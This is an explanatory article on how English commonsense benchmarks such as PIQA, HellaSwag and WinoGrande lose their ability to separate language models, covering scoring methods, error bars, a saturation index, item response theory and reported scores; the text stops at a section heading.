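# Why English commonsense benchmarks such as PIQA stop distinguishing language models

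## PIQA and the English commonsense benchmarks

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of everyday questions, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare language models. Each question, called an item, has a short list of answer options, one of which is labeled correct. The best-known English examples (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA) appeared between late 2018 and early 2020. When they were released, people answered between 84% and 96% of the items correctly, and the best models scored 15 to 48 percentage points lower.

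That gap left room for better models to score higher than worse ones. A benchmark's ability to show reliable score differences between models that differ in ability is called its discriminative power. Strong models have since closed most of the gap and now score close together near the top of the scale, where a half-point lead is weak evidence of a difference in ability. *Global PIQA* (2025), a multilingual successor, notes that PIQA results still appear in the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 model families.

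### What the tests mean by common sense

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) defines common sense as the unspoken knowledge people share about everyday situations. Some of it is physical (a car is heavier than an apple), some social (a gift makes its recipient happy) and some temporal (an egg cooks faster than a cake bakes).

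PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) tests physical commonsense, which Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) define as a common understanding of the properties of everyday objects and their affordances, the actions an object makes possible. In practice, this category has no sharp boundary. The *Global PIQA* organisers requested items about physical properties, found that many contributors had written about something else, and widened their definition to include temporal relations and basic world knowledge.

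"Reasoning" is a loose word in this literature too. Models are scored only on whether they pick the option that people consider sensible, so a model gets the same score whether it worked out the answer, remembered it or guessed.

Such questions were expected to be hard because of reporting bias, which means that people seldom write down what everyone already knows. In an example from Bisk and colleagues, few texts warn against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick, so a model that learns only from text might never learn to avoid it.

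In one PIQA item, the goal is to separate egg whites from the yolk using a water bottle. One solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. The other is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Both solutions end with suction lifting the yolk, but only the first would create that suction. Squeezing drives air out of the bottle. When the hand relaxes, the plastic springs back, the pressure inside drops, and the outside air pushes the yolk in. Steady pushing doesn't cause this pressure drop. Since the two solutions share most of their vocabulary, knowing which words tend to occur near "egg" is little help in choosing between them.

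### How PIQA came about

Bisk and colleagues first asked annotators to invent pairs of tasks and tools from nothing. Reporting bias strongly affected the results, because people thought of forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. The researchers then gave each annotator a link to a page on instructables.com, where hobbyists post instructions for building, cooking and repairing things, to glance through for inspiration. The pages came from six categories (costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop), and annotators were meant to write two items for each page.

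For each item the annotator wrote three pieces of text:

- a goal, which had to make sense without the web page and require physical knowledge;
- a valid solution;
- a "trick", a similar-sounding solution that would lead someone into a mistake.

The instructions told annotators to write subtle tricks and ruled out absurd ones, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. Many annotators changed a single word, added a negation or altered a number. In roughly 60% of items, the two solutions differ by one or two words.

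Annotators qualified by distinguishing well-formed goal-solution pairs from underspecified ones with more than 80% accuracy. Other annotators then answered the finished items, and the researchers discarded items with low agreement. This also removed some correct items that required expert knowledge, such as the meaning of woodworking terms. Finally, the researchers applied AFLite, an algorithm that removes items whose answers simple classifiers can predict.

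Correct and incorrect solutions look much alike on the surface. They average 21.3 words each, their length distributions nearly coincide, and at least 85% of the vocabulary overlaps in every word class. Some labels are less clear-cut than the one in the egg example, because both solutions would work and the "correct" one is merely more convenient. In one such item, the goal is to set every clock in the house accurately. The solution labeled incorrect would more or less work, but it involves an elaborate relay in which one person shouts out the time from a solar clock.

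### The hidden test set and the first scores

The finished dataset has about 16,000 training items, 2,000 development items and 3,000 test items. The exact counts, as the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow lists them, are 16,113, 1,838 and 3,084. ("Validation set" is another name for the development items.)

Bisk and colleagues kept the test labels on a leaderboard, hidden even from themselves. To get a test score, a team had to upload its model as a software container, at most once a week, so that nobody could tune a model by trial and error against the test items. The labels were hidden, so the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, has only the test questions.

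Hiding the test labels protects them well but is inconvenient, and very large models were often too big to run on a test server. Most language-model papers therefore report accuracy on the 1,838 development items, whose labels anyone can download. Li and colleagues did so for this reason. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a documented standard for evaluating language models, requires using the test items if their labels are public and the development items otherwise. For PIQA, it also uses a fixed sample of 1,000 items to save computation. Two "PIQA scores" may therefore come from different sets of items.

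The original results are for three models from 2018 and 2019, each fine-tuned, that is, trained further on PIQA's own training items. On the test set OpenAI's GPT reached 69.2%, Google's BERT 66.8% and Facebook's RoBERTa 77.1%, where random guessing gives 50%. BERT's last place is no surprise, because AFLite had selected the items using BERT's own representations of them. (The abstract of the published paper puts large models at about 75%, whereas that of the preprint, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, has about 77%. The results tables agree with each other.)

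The human score of 94.9% is a majority vote, not an average of individual scores, and the voters had all scored at least 90% on the qualification task. Voting corrects some individual mistakes. For example, three people who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, would be right 97.2% of the time by majority vote. The human score was also measured on the development items, because the test labels were unavailable. RoBERTa scored 79.2% on those items, so the gap was 15.7 points, rather than the 17.8 points found by using RoBERTa's test score.

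The human score of 94.9% is not an upper limit. When Bisk and colleagues reviewed the models' mistakes, they found some answers that were right but took a web search to confirm, and they concluded that models trained on large amounts of web text might well exceed the human score.

### Four neighbouring benchmarks

PIQA rarely appears alone. Developers usually report it next to several of the following tests.

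*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can pick the real continuation of a passage from a video caption or how-to article when the other options are machine-written. Each item has four endings, so random guessing gets 25% right.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) collects sentences with a blank that one of two nouns or names must fill. The format follows an older puzzle in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase and the reader must decide which of them is too large. Random guessing gets 50% right.

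*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin et al., 2019) pairs a short social situation with a question about someone's motives, feelings or likely next action. Each question has three options, so chance accuracy is 33.3%.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) consists of questions that crowd workers wrote around related concepts from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts. In one question, for example, the right answer is "waterfall" and the wrong answers include "bridge" and "valley". Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

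| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Development items | Human score at release | Best model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 1,838 | 94.9% | 77.1% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 10,042 | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 1,267 | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 1,954 | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 1,221 | 88.9% | 55.9% |

Raw percentages in these rows are hard to compare because the chance level differs between benchmarks. A common correction, one of the options in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the distance from chance to 100%. RoBERTa's 77.1% on PIQA then becomes 54% and BERT's 55.9% on CommonsenseQA becomes 45%, which reduces the difference between them from 21 points to 9.

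### Cloze scoring and generation scoring

The early results all came from fine-tuned models. Today's models mostly answer without training on the benchmark's training set, and evaluators get answers from them in two main ways.

Cloze scoring suits base models, which are trained only to predict text and not tuned to follow instructions. The evaluator gives the model the goal followed by one option, then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Each option is scored separately, so the options never appear together in the model's input. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

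A longer option tends to end up with a lower total, however sensible it is, because each additional token brings another probability below one. For example, suppose the goal is "To cool a hot drink quickly," with two possible solutions, and each word is one token for simplicity. The probabilities here are invented.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Total log-probability | Per token | Per character |
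|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrap it in foil | 4 | 15 | −10.0 | −2.50 | −0.67 |
| pour it back and forth between two cups | 8 | 39 | −14.4 | −1.80 | −0.37 |

The foil has the higher total log-probability, −10.0 against −14.4, which makes it about 80 times as probable as the sensible answer under the model. Length normalisation divides each total by the option's number of tokens or characters, and with either one the sensible answer scores higher. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also describes dividing by length in bytes, so that the result does not depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Another method subtracts the log-probability that the option would have without the question, so that a phrase gains nothing from being common in general.

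No single method of scoring the answer options is best for every model and benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four methods on 15 base models. Dividing each option's total log-probability by its number of characters was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag but for only seven on PIQA. The choice of method matters less when the options have the same length, as they nearly do in many PIQA items, because dividing both totals by the same number cannot change their order.

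In generation scoring, the prompt contains the goal and all the options, the model writes a reply, and a program searches the reply for the chosen option. In the drink example, a reply that chooses the two cups earns one point, whatever probability the model would have given to the sentence. *Global PIQA* recommends this format for most purposes and cloze scoring for base models. A third, intermediate format labels the options with letters and compares only the model's probabilities for the letters. Small base models often do poorly on this format because they have not learned how multiple-choice questions work.

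The question format can determine whether a benchmark separates two models. Gu and colleagues give an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B had published scores of 59.4% and 60.2% under cloze scoring, but 67.6% and 78.6% with lettered options. In a more extreme case, Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two evaluation setups that differed in format, normalisation and several other choices, and the second ranking largely reversed the first. A tie between two models on PIQA may therefore come from the scoring method rather than the items.

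### Saturation and contamination

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. The top scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows, which may be below 100%, for instance because some labels are wrong. If the best models are tied but still far from that ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Passing the human score does not by itself indicate saturation, because two models can both exceed the human score of 94.9% on PIQA and still differ reliably from each other.

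Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, were in the text from which a model learned. Benchmarks with public answers are exposed to it, but contamination can occur without producing near-perfect scores, and models can reach such scores without it.

A benchmark can saturate even if its test questions never leak into training data. If the questions are easy, every strong model will answer nearly all of them correctly, and their scores will be close together. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation across 60 benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private.

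A contaminated benchmark can also remain unsaturated. The training text may contain a question without its answer, or an item may appear only once among trillions of tokens and leave the model with nothing useful. Even perfect recall raises the score little if few items leaked. For example, if a model would normally get 80% on PIQA's development items, and 5% of them (about 92) leaked with their answers, answering all 92 correctly would lift its score to only 81%. Contamination can even produce a clear difference in score between two equally able models when only one has trained on the items.

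## Measuring whether a benchmark still separates models

A benchmark separates two models when the gap between their scores is too large to attribute to chance. A two-point lead is convincing on a test with 100,000 items but is almost no evidence of a real difference on a test with 50, where it amounts to one item.

### The margin of error of a score

Luck enters through the choice of items. PIQA's 1,838 development items are a few of the countless everyday questions that annotators might have written, and another 1,838 would have given each model a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score on the whole pool. For an accuracy p (written as a fraction) on n independent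 items, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 95% on PIQA's 1,838 development items has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,838), which is 0.0051, or about half a point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about one point, on either side of the score. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

If two models answer separate draws of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

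√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For scores of 95% and 93% on 1,838 items each, this comes to 0.78 points. The two-point gap is then 2.6 standard errors wide. By convention a difference counts as statistically significant beyond 1.96 standard errors, a distance that two equally able models would exceed by chance one time in 20. At these scores, a gap of about 1.5 points is enough.

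On most benchmarks, the items stand in for an ability, so a lead that would vanish on other, equally good items is poor evidence about that ability. The choice of items therefore adds uncertainty even though every model answers the same 1,838. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts treating the items as fixed where the exact questions are all that matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

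The formula also assumes that the items are independent. When several items share a source, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the test provides less evidence than the same number of independent items would. Miller found that correcting for such clusters made the standard error 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, an English reading exam, and three times as large on DROP, where many questions share one passage. PIQA may have a mild form of this problem, since its annotators were meant to write two items for each web page. In the worst case, where a model gets both items in every pair right or both wrong, the standard error at 95% accuracy would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

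### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models with PIQA scores have usually answered the same items, but the formula for separate samples ignores this. Some items are hard for every model. A sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference between the scores.

A paired comparison accounts for how much two models agree on which items are hard. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item, then calculates the standard error of those differences. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), where the covariance grows as the models agree more. The unpaired formula treats that term as zero.

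Here is an invented example in which model A scores 95% and model B 93%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,677 | 69 |
| **A wrong** | 32 | 60 |

The models tie on 1,737 items, so only the other 101 help determine which is better. A leads by 69 − 32 = 37 items, or two points. The paired standard error is close to √101 / 1,838, about 0.55 points instead of 0.78, so the same two-point gap is 3.7 standard errors. Even a gap of 1.1 points would have been significant.

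The sign test is simpler and leads to the same conclusion. It drops the ties and calculates how often 101 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 69 to 32. Wang shows that this test, the paired formula and the bootstrap (recalculating the gap on many random resamples of the items) give practically the same answer.

The sign test also shows that a half-point lead on PIQA is weak evidence of a real difference. Half a point is nine items, and a nine-item lead is significant only if the two models disagree on at most 17 items (a 13 to 4 split). Two models near 95% each miss 90 items or more, so the lead would be significant only if they missed almost exactly the same ones.

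Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, two models near 95% on PIQA must differ by about one point, or 18 items, for PIQA to separate them. Wang suspects the rule holds because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models get similar items wrong. It fails for models that score close to random guessing on multiple-choice tests, because their errors have little in common.

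Generation scoring adds another source of noise, because a model may choose different options when it answers the same item twice. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Two such models must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, or 8 in a paired one, for the difference to be distinguished from noise. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Repeated runs don't help cloze scoring, because the model's probabilities for the options are the same each time.

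Miller advises against reducing noise between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it samples words. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested, and may only turn noise between runs into noise between items, which repeating the runs does not remove.

A statistically significant difference can still be trivial. Wang describes two models taking a true-or-false test, one with a 60% chance of answering each item correctly and the other with a 61% chance. With enough runs, the second model is significantly better, but both would score 100% if they gave their most frequent answer to each item.

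### The saturation index

These tests compare two models at a time, and the paired version needs each model's answer to every item. Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure of a whole benchmark that needs only the scores on a public leaderboard. Their saturation index takes five steps:

1. Take the five highest scores on the leaderboard, s₁ down to s₅.
2. Replace the number of items, n, with an "effective" number, n to the power 0.5 (its square root).
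3. Calculate the standard error of the difference between s₁ and s₅ with the unpaired formula, using the effective number of items.
4. Divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by that standard error. The result, R, is the gap measured in standard errors.
5. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort its values into five bins. The right-hand column gives the range of R for each bin.

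| Saturation | Index | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The 60 include PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, but the total does not reveal which half any one of them falls in. (The study also looked for properties that predict saturation, and age and test size stood out.)

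The second step has a larger effect than it appears to. Suppose the best model on PIQA scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The index is calculated as if PIQA had about 43 items, the square root of 1,838. The standard error of the difference is then 5.1 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high saturation. The gap would have to reach about 10 points to be significant.

Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 makes every item count in full. The standard error returns to 0.78 points, R is 2.6 and the index is about 0.001, which is very low saturation. A gap of 1.5 points is then significant. The index has moved three bins, although the scores and the test are unchanged.

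Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices affect their results:

| Change to the index | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, did not change at all. The order is therefore fairly stable. With exponent 1, however, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same bin, although Akhtar and colleagues report that most changes are between neighbouring bins. The index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are. The finding that about half of all benchmarks are saturated is much less reliable, and it errs on the high side. A higher exponent shrinks the standard error and so lowers every index, so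 with exponent 1 the count of 29 could only fall or stay the same.

Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors are tiny. One could object that large tests are meant to have tiny standard errors. A better defence of the lower exponent is that leaderboard scores often come from different prompts and scoring setups, which adds error that more items would not remove.

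The study's worked cases show that neither exponent suits the bins perfectly. The cases cover mathematics (MATH-500), programming (LiveCodeBench), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) and a regularly updated mixture of tasks (LiveBench). The last column gives the index calculated from the same gaps with exponent 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap from first to fifth (points) | Index, exponent 0.5 | Index, exponent 1 |
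|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

With exponent 0.5, the 11.4-point gap among the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam is 1.2 standard errors wide. By the usual threshold of 1.96, these models are tied, yet the benchmark counts as having low saturation. With exponent 1, MATH-500 would drop into the "low" bin, even though its top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap that is still not significant.

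Part of the reason is that the index compares the best of five scores with the worst. The scores of five equally able models with independent errors would, on average, span about 2.3 standard errors of a single score. That gives an R of about 1.6 and an index below 0.1, even though the scores differ only by chance. A paired test is better for choosing between two particular models.

### Ties below the ceiling

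LiveBench has the highest index in the table, though its top scores are only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning a tie that better models may still break.

The index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it doesn't test whether scores are close to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 79% or 99%. Their 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that are merely stagnant. Telling the two apart takes outside information, such as whether the items that the best models get wrong have faulty labels. The models have little room left to improve if most of those labels are faulty, but more if the labels are sound.

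The spread of scores among top models is a simpler measure with the same limitation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) combines 452 public benchmarks to help banks choose models, and gives more weight to benchmarks with a wide spread of scores among the ten best models of the previous 12 months. As these models' scores on a benchmark converge, its weight falls towards zero without anyone having to retire it. But the spread doesn't account for test size, so a small test can appear to separate models because its scores are noisy.

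### Item response theory

A benchmark's total score hides the fact that some items do far more of the separating than others. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each item by a curve that relates the ability of the test-taker to the chance of a correct answer. In the two-parameter version the curve is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. On an item with high discrimination, slightly weaker models mostly fail and slightly stronger ones mostly pass. Researchers estimate all these values together from a large grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item.

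The curve also gives the information an item provides about a model's ability, a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* plots this standard error, which shows the range of abilities over which a test is precise. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.02 when it has a 98% chance, so it takes about 13 of the easier items to provide as much information as one item at 50%. An item that every model passes produces a tie in every paired comparison.

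Guessing makes two-option tests such as PIQA and WinoGrande even less informative, because some correct answers are luck and the evaluator can't tell which. A three-parameter version of the curve adds a floor, here 50%, to even a very weak model's chance of success. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is then 75% and the item's information is 0.083, a third of what it would be without guessing.

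In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) applied the three-parameter curve to 29 datasets, including the five commonsense benchmarks described above. They used 18 models from the generation of BERT and RoBERTa, each saved at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers. For every item, they calculated the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL. A steep slope there means that a somewhat better model would be noticeably more likely to pass the item, so the item can still separate the two.

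Vania and colleagues found that HellaSwag was one of the three datasets best able to separate the strongest models of the day, while most WinoGrande items were hard for all of those models. Multiple-choice tests with short questions, including PIQA, had relatively low discrimination compared with tests in which the model selects a span of text as its answer. They suggest this may be because span selection allows many more possible answers.

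The gap between a model's score and the human score was a poor guide to headroom. Across 22 datasets, the gap between RoBERTa and people had a correlation of only 0.21 with the headroom measure. A model can score far below people on a dataset whose remaining items hardly separate strong models.

These results are now out of date because headroom depends on the best model at the time. Vania and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis as models improve. Hudson notes that by 2026 the leading models' scores on HellaSwag were approaching a ceiling near 95%. HellaSwag's place near the top was less secure than most even in 2021, since it was one of only five datasets whose headroom changed appreciably when the researchers refitted the curves without the four strongest models.

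Item response theory also cannot determine an item's discrimination from the data if all models pass the item or all fail it, because a curve of any steepness fits equally well when placed far enough from the models' abilities. Such items made up 4% of the data in 2021. The share would be much larger on a saturated benchmark, so the estimates are weakest for the benchmarks where evaluators most want them.

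Wang raises a broader doubt. When a model's answers vary from run to run, one right or wrong answer reveals little about an item, and an evaluator who blames particular items for a strange result may be chasing noise. Wang cites two earlier analyses in which item response theory worked poorly on language models. Averaging over many runs would help, as would answers from many dissimilar models. (The 90 sets of answers from 2021 came from only 18 models, so they were far from independent.)

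Other researchers are building on the theory despite these doubts. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses existing results to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each item, then selects items that match the ability of the model under test, as adaptive exams do for students. This avoids wasting effort on items that are far too easy or too hard. It can't separate the best models if even the benchmark's hardest items are easy for them.

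*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same idea into an economic model. In it, an item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading language models, and contamination reduces its value further. As language models improve, only a shrinking set of hard items remains useful for telling them apart. This result follows from the economic model's assumptions and is not an independent finding, but the two-parameter curve implies much the same.

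### One scale for many benchmarks

The two-parameter curve can also describe whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treated each benchmark as a single item. The curve predicts a model's score from one ability value for the model and a difficulty and slope for the benchmark. The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

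Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Predicted WinoGrande scores flatten out as ability rises. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an estimated ability of 1.60, which gives a predicted score of 83.2%. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, have estimated abilities of 2.51 and 2.65 at their highest reasoning settings, which give predicted scores of 92.5% and 93.4%.

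The predicted gap between o3 and GPT-5 is 0.9 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models near 93% would need to be about 1.4 points apart for WinoGrande's 1,267 development items to tell them apart, so the predicted gap is too small. At GPT-5's level, a given gain in ability raises the score by only a quarter as much as at the middle of the curve. The percentages are rough because the basic curve runs from 0% to 100% and ignores the 50% that guessing earns on WinoGrande, but a curve that started at 50% would also flatten near the top.

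A single number for ability misses some differences between models. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the curve explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the index combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which gives each estimate a measure of uncertainty. The index still includes PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists them among the tests whose scores come from the developers. Even after a test stops being able to rank the best models, it can still rank weaker ones, and its old scores help place models from 2020 on the same scale as today's.

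## How scores approached the ceiling

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 82.8% on PIQA. The model was not trained on PIQA's training items and had only a few solved examples in its prompt, yet it beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 77.1%. In November 2026 the Chinese company Baidu listed 96.0% for a new model. Scores did not rise steadily between those two results.

The table below lists, by date, the scores developers reported for their own models. Those for GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 come from the models' technical reports. The others come from LLM Reference's *PIQA* page (2026), a tracker that copies scores and settings from developers' papers and model cards (the descriptions they publish with a model). A "shot" is one solved example in the prompt, and a dash marks a detail missing from the listing.

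| Model | Developer | Year | PIQA score | Shots | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | OpenAI | 2020 | 82.8% | several | cloze |
| Gopher 280B | DeepMind | 2021 | 81.8% | 0 | "accuracy" |
| Chinchilla 70B | DeepMind | 2022 | 81.8% | 0 | – |
| Llama 2 34B | Meta | 2023 | 81.9% | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 85.6% | – | – |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct | Microsoft | 2024 | 88.6% | 5 | – |
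| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 84.7% | 0 | cloze |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2025 | 83.3% | 0 | – |
| Hy4-flash-base | Tencent | 2026 | 84.4% | 4 | – |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 2026 | 96.0% | 5 | exact match |

LLM Reference ranks 21 models in a single list, with ERNIE 7.4 points ahead of the runner-up. The ranking is unreliable because much of that lead probably comes from how Baidu scored the answers.

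### Why some models score 84% and others 96%

The best evidence is in two sets of results from 2026. Baidu's model card, as LLM Reference quotes it, lists four PIQA scores, from 93.6% to 96.0%. Tencent's card lists five, from 83.8% to 85.3%. The scores on each card are close together, but the lowest on Baidu's card is 8.3 points above the highest on Tencent's.

Ability alone probably doesn't explain this, because Baidu would have had to compare four strong models and Tencent five weak ones. According to *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Baidu's comparison included Tencent's earlier model, Hy3-preview-Base. The quoted row doesn't show which score belongs to which rival, but if Hy3 is one of the four, it scored at least 93.6%, which would make Tencent's newer Hy4-flash-base nine points worse than its predecessor.

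Few-shot examples are not a good explanation either, since Baidu used five and Tencent apparently used four. GPT-3 gained only about two points from having any examples, and that comparison mixes development and test items.

The remaining factor is the scoring method. "Exact match" scores generated text, so the prompt has to show both solutions, which cloze scoring never does. A model that could pick the right solution when shown both may still give the wrong one a higher probability under cloze scoring, because its wording is more common.

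Seeing both solutions should help a great deal on PIQA, where most pairs differ by only a word or two. Bisk and colleagues found that a button highlighting these differences substantially improved human annotators' accuracy and speed.

The older scores fit this account. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than Phi-3.5-MoE but scored four points lower, and DeepSeek used cloze scoring. A large effect would not be surprising, since Llama 3 8B's published scores on ARC-Challenge differ by 18 points between cloze scoring and lettered options. Tuning cannot explain ERNIE's lead, because Baidu's release announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), describes the model as a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, with no later training.

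A direct test would score one model both ways, using the same items and examples. Without such a test, the most likely explanation is that most of the gap between the two rows comes from the difference in scoring, and a smaller part from a difference in ability.

Whether PIQA looks saturated also depends on the scoring method. Among scores known or likely to come from cloze scoring, the best have risen from about 82% to about 85% in six years, which looks more like stagnation than saturation. In Baidu's generation-scored results, the models are close to any plausible ceiling.

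### HellaSwag and WinoGrande

The same caution applies to the two benchmarks that developers report most often alongside PIQA, and their scores also come from the developers' technical reports.

| Model | Year | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 2020 | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| People, at each benchmark's release | 2019 | 95.6% | 94.0% |

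On HellaSwag, GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human score less than four years after the benchmark appeared. WinoGrande scores rose more slowly. Gemma 3 27B's lower scores don't mean that progress reversed, because it is a small model by the standards of its year. OpenAI and Google also may have scored the tests differently, although both used ten examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande.

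### Why the ceiling is below 100%

A model that knew everything about household physics would still lose points on PIQA, because some items have the wrong solution labeled as correct and others have two solutions that both work. When both work, the model has no sound basis for choosing the one the annotator had in mind. The clock item described earlier is an example. Another is an item about making a hard-shelled taco, where one solution puts the filling "onto" the shell and the other puts it "into" the shell. Many cooks could follow either instruction without trouble.

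If a fraction w of the items have wrong labels, and a fraction a have two equally good answers, a perfect model can expect to score

ceiling = 1 − w − a/2

because it matches the label on about half of the ambiguous items. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of PIQA's labels are wrong and another 4% of its items are ambiguous. The ceiling is then 96%. The ambiguous items also add noise. With 74 of them among the 1,838 development items, luck alone would typically move a perfect model's score by about a quarter of a point in either direction.

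Bisk and colleagues don't give the real values of w and a, though they remark that some of the models' "mistakes" were correct. These values matter because a model scoring 96.0% misses about 74 development items, and how much a better model can improve depends on how many of those are faulty.

Items that require specialist knowledge lower the human score, but they have a right answer, so they do not lower the ceiling for a model that can produce it. Some of these items evidently survived validation, since the researchers needed web searches to check certain answers. On those items, a model trained on millions of pages of craft instructions has an advantage over a typical annotator, which fits the original paper's suggestion that web-trained models might overtake people.

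To score well above the ceiling, a model would have to match faulty labels more often than chance allows. It could do so only by learning something other than physical knowledge, such as the annotators' habits or the labels themselves.

### Passing the human score

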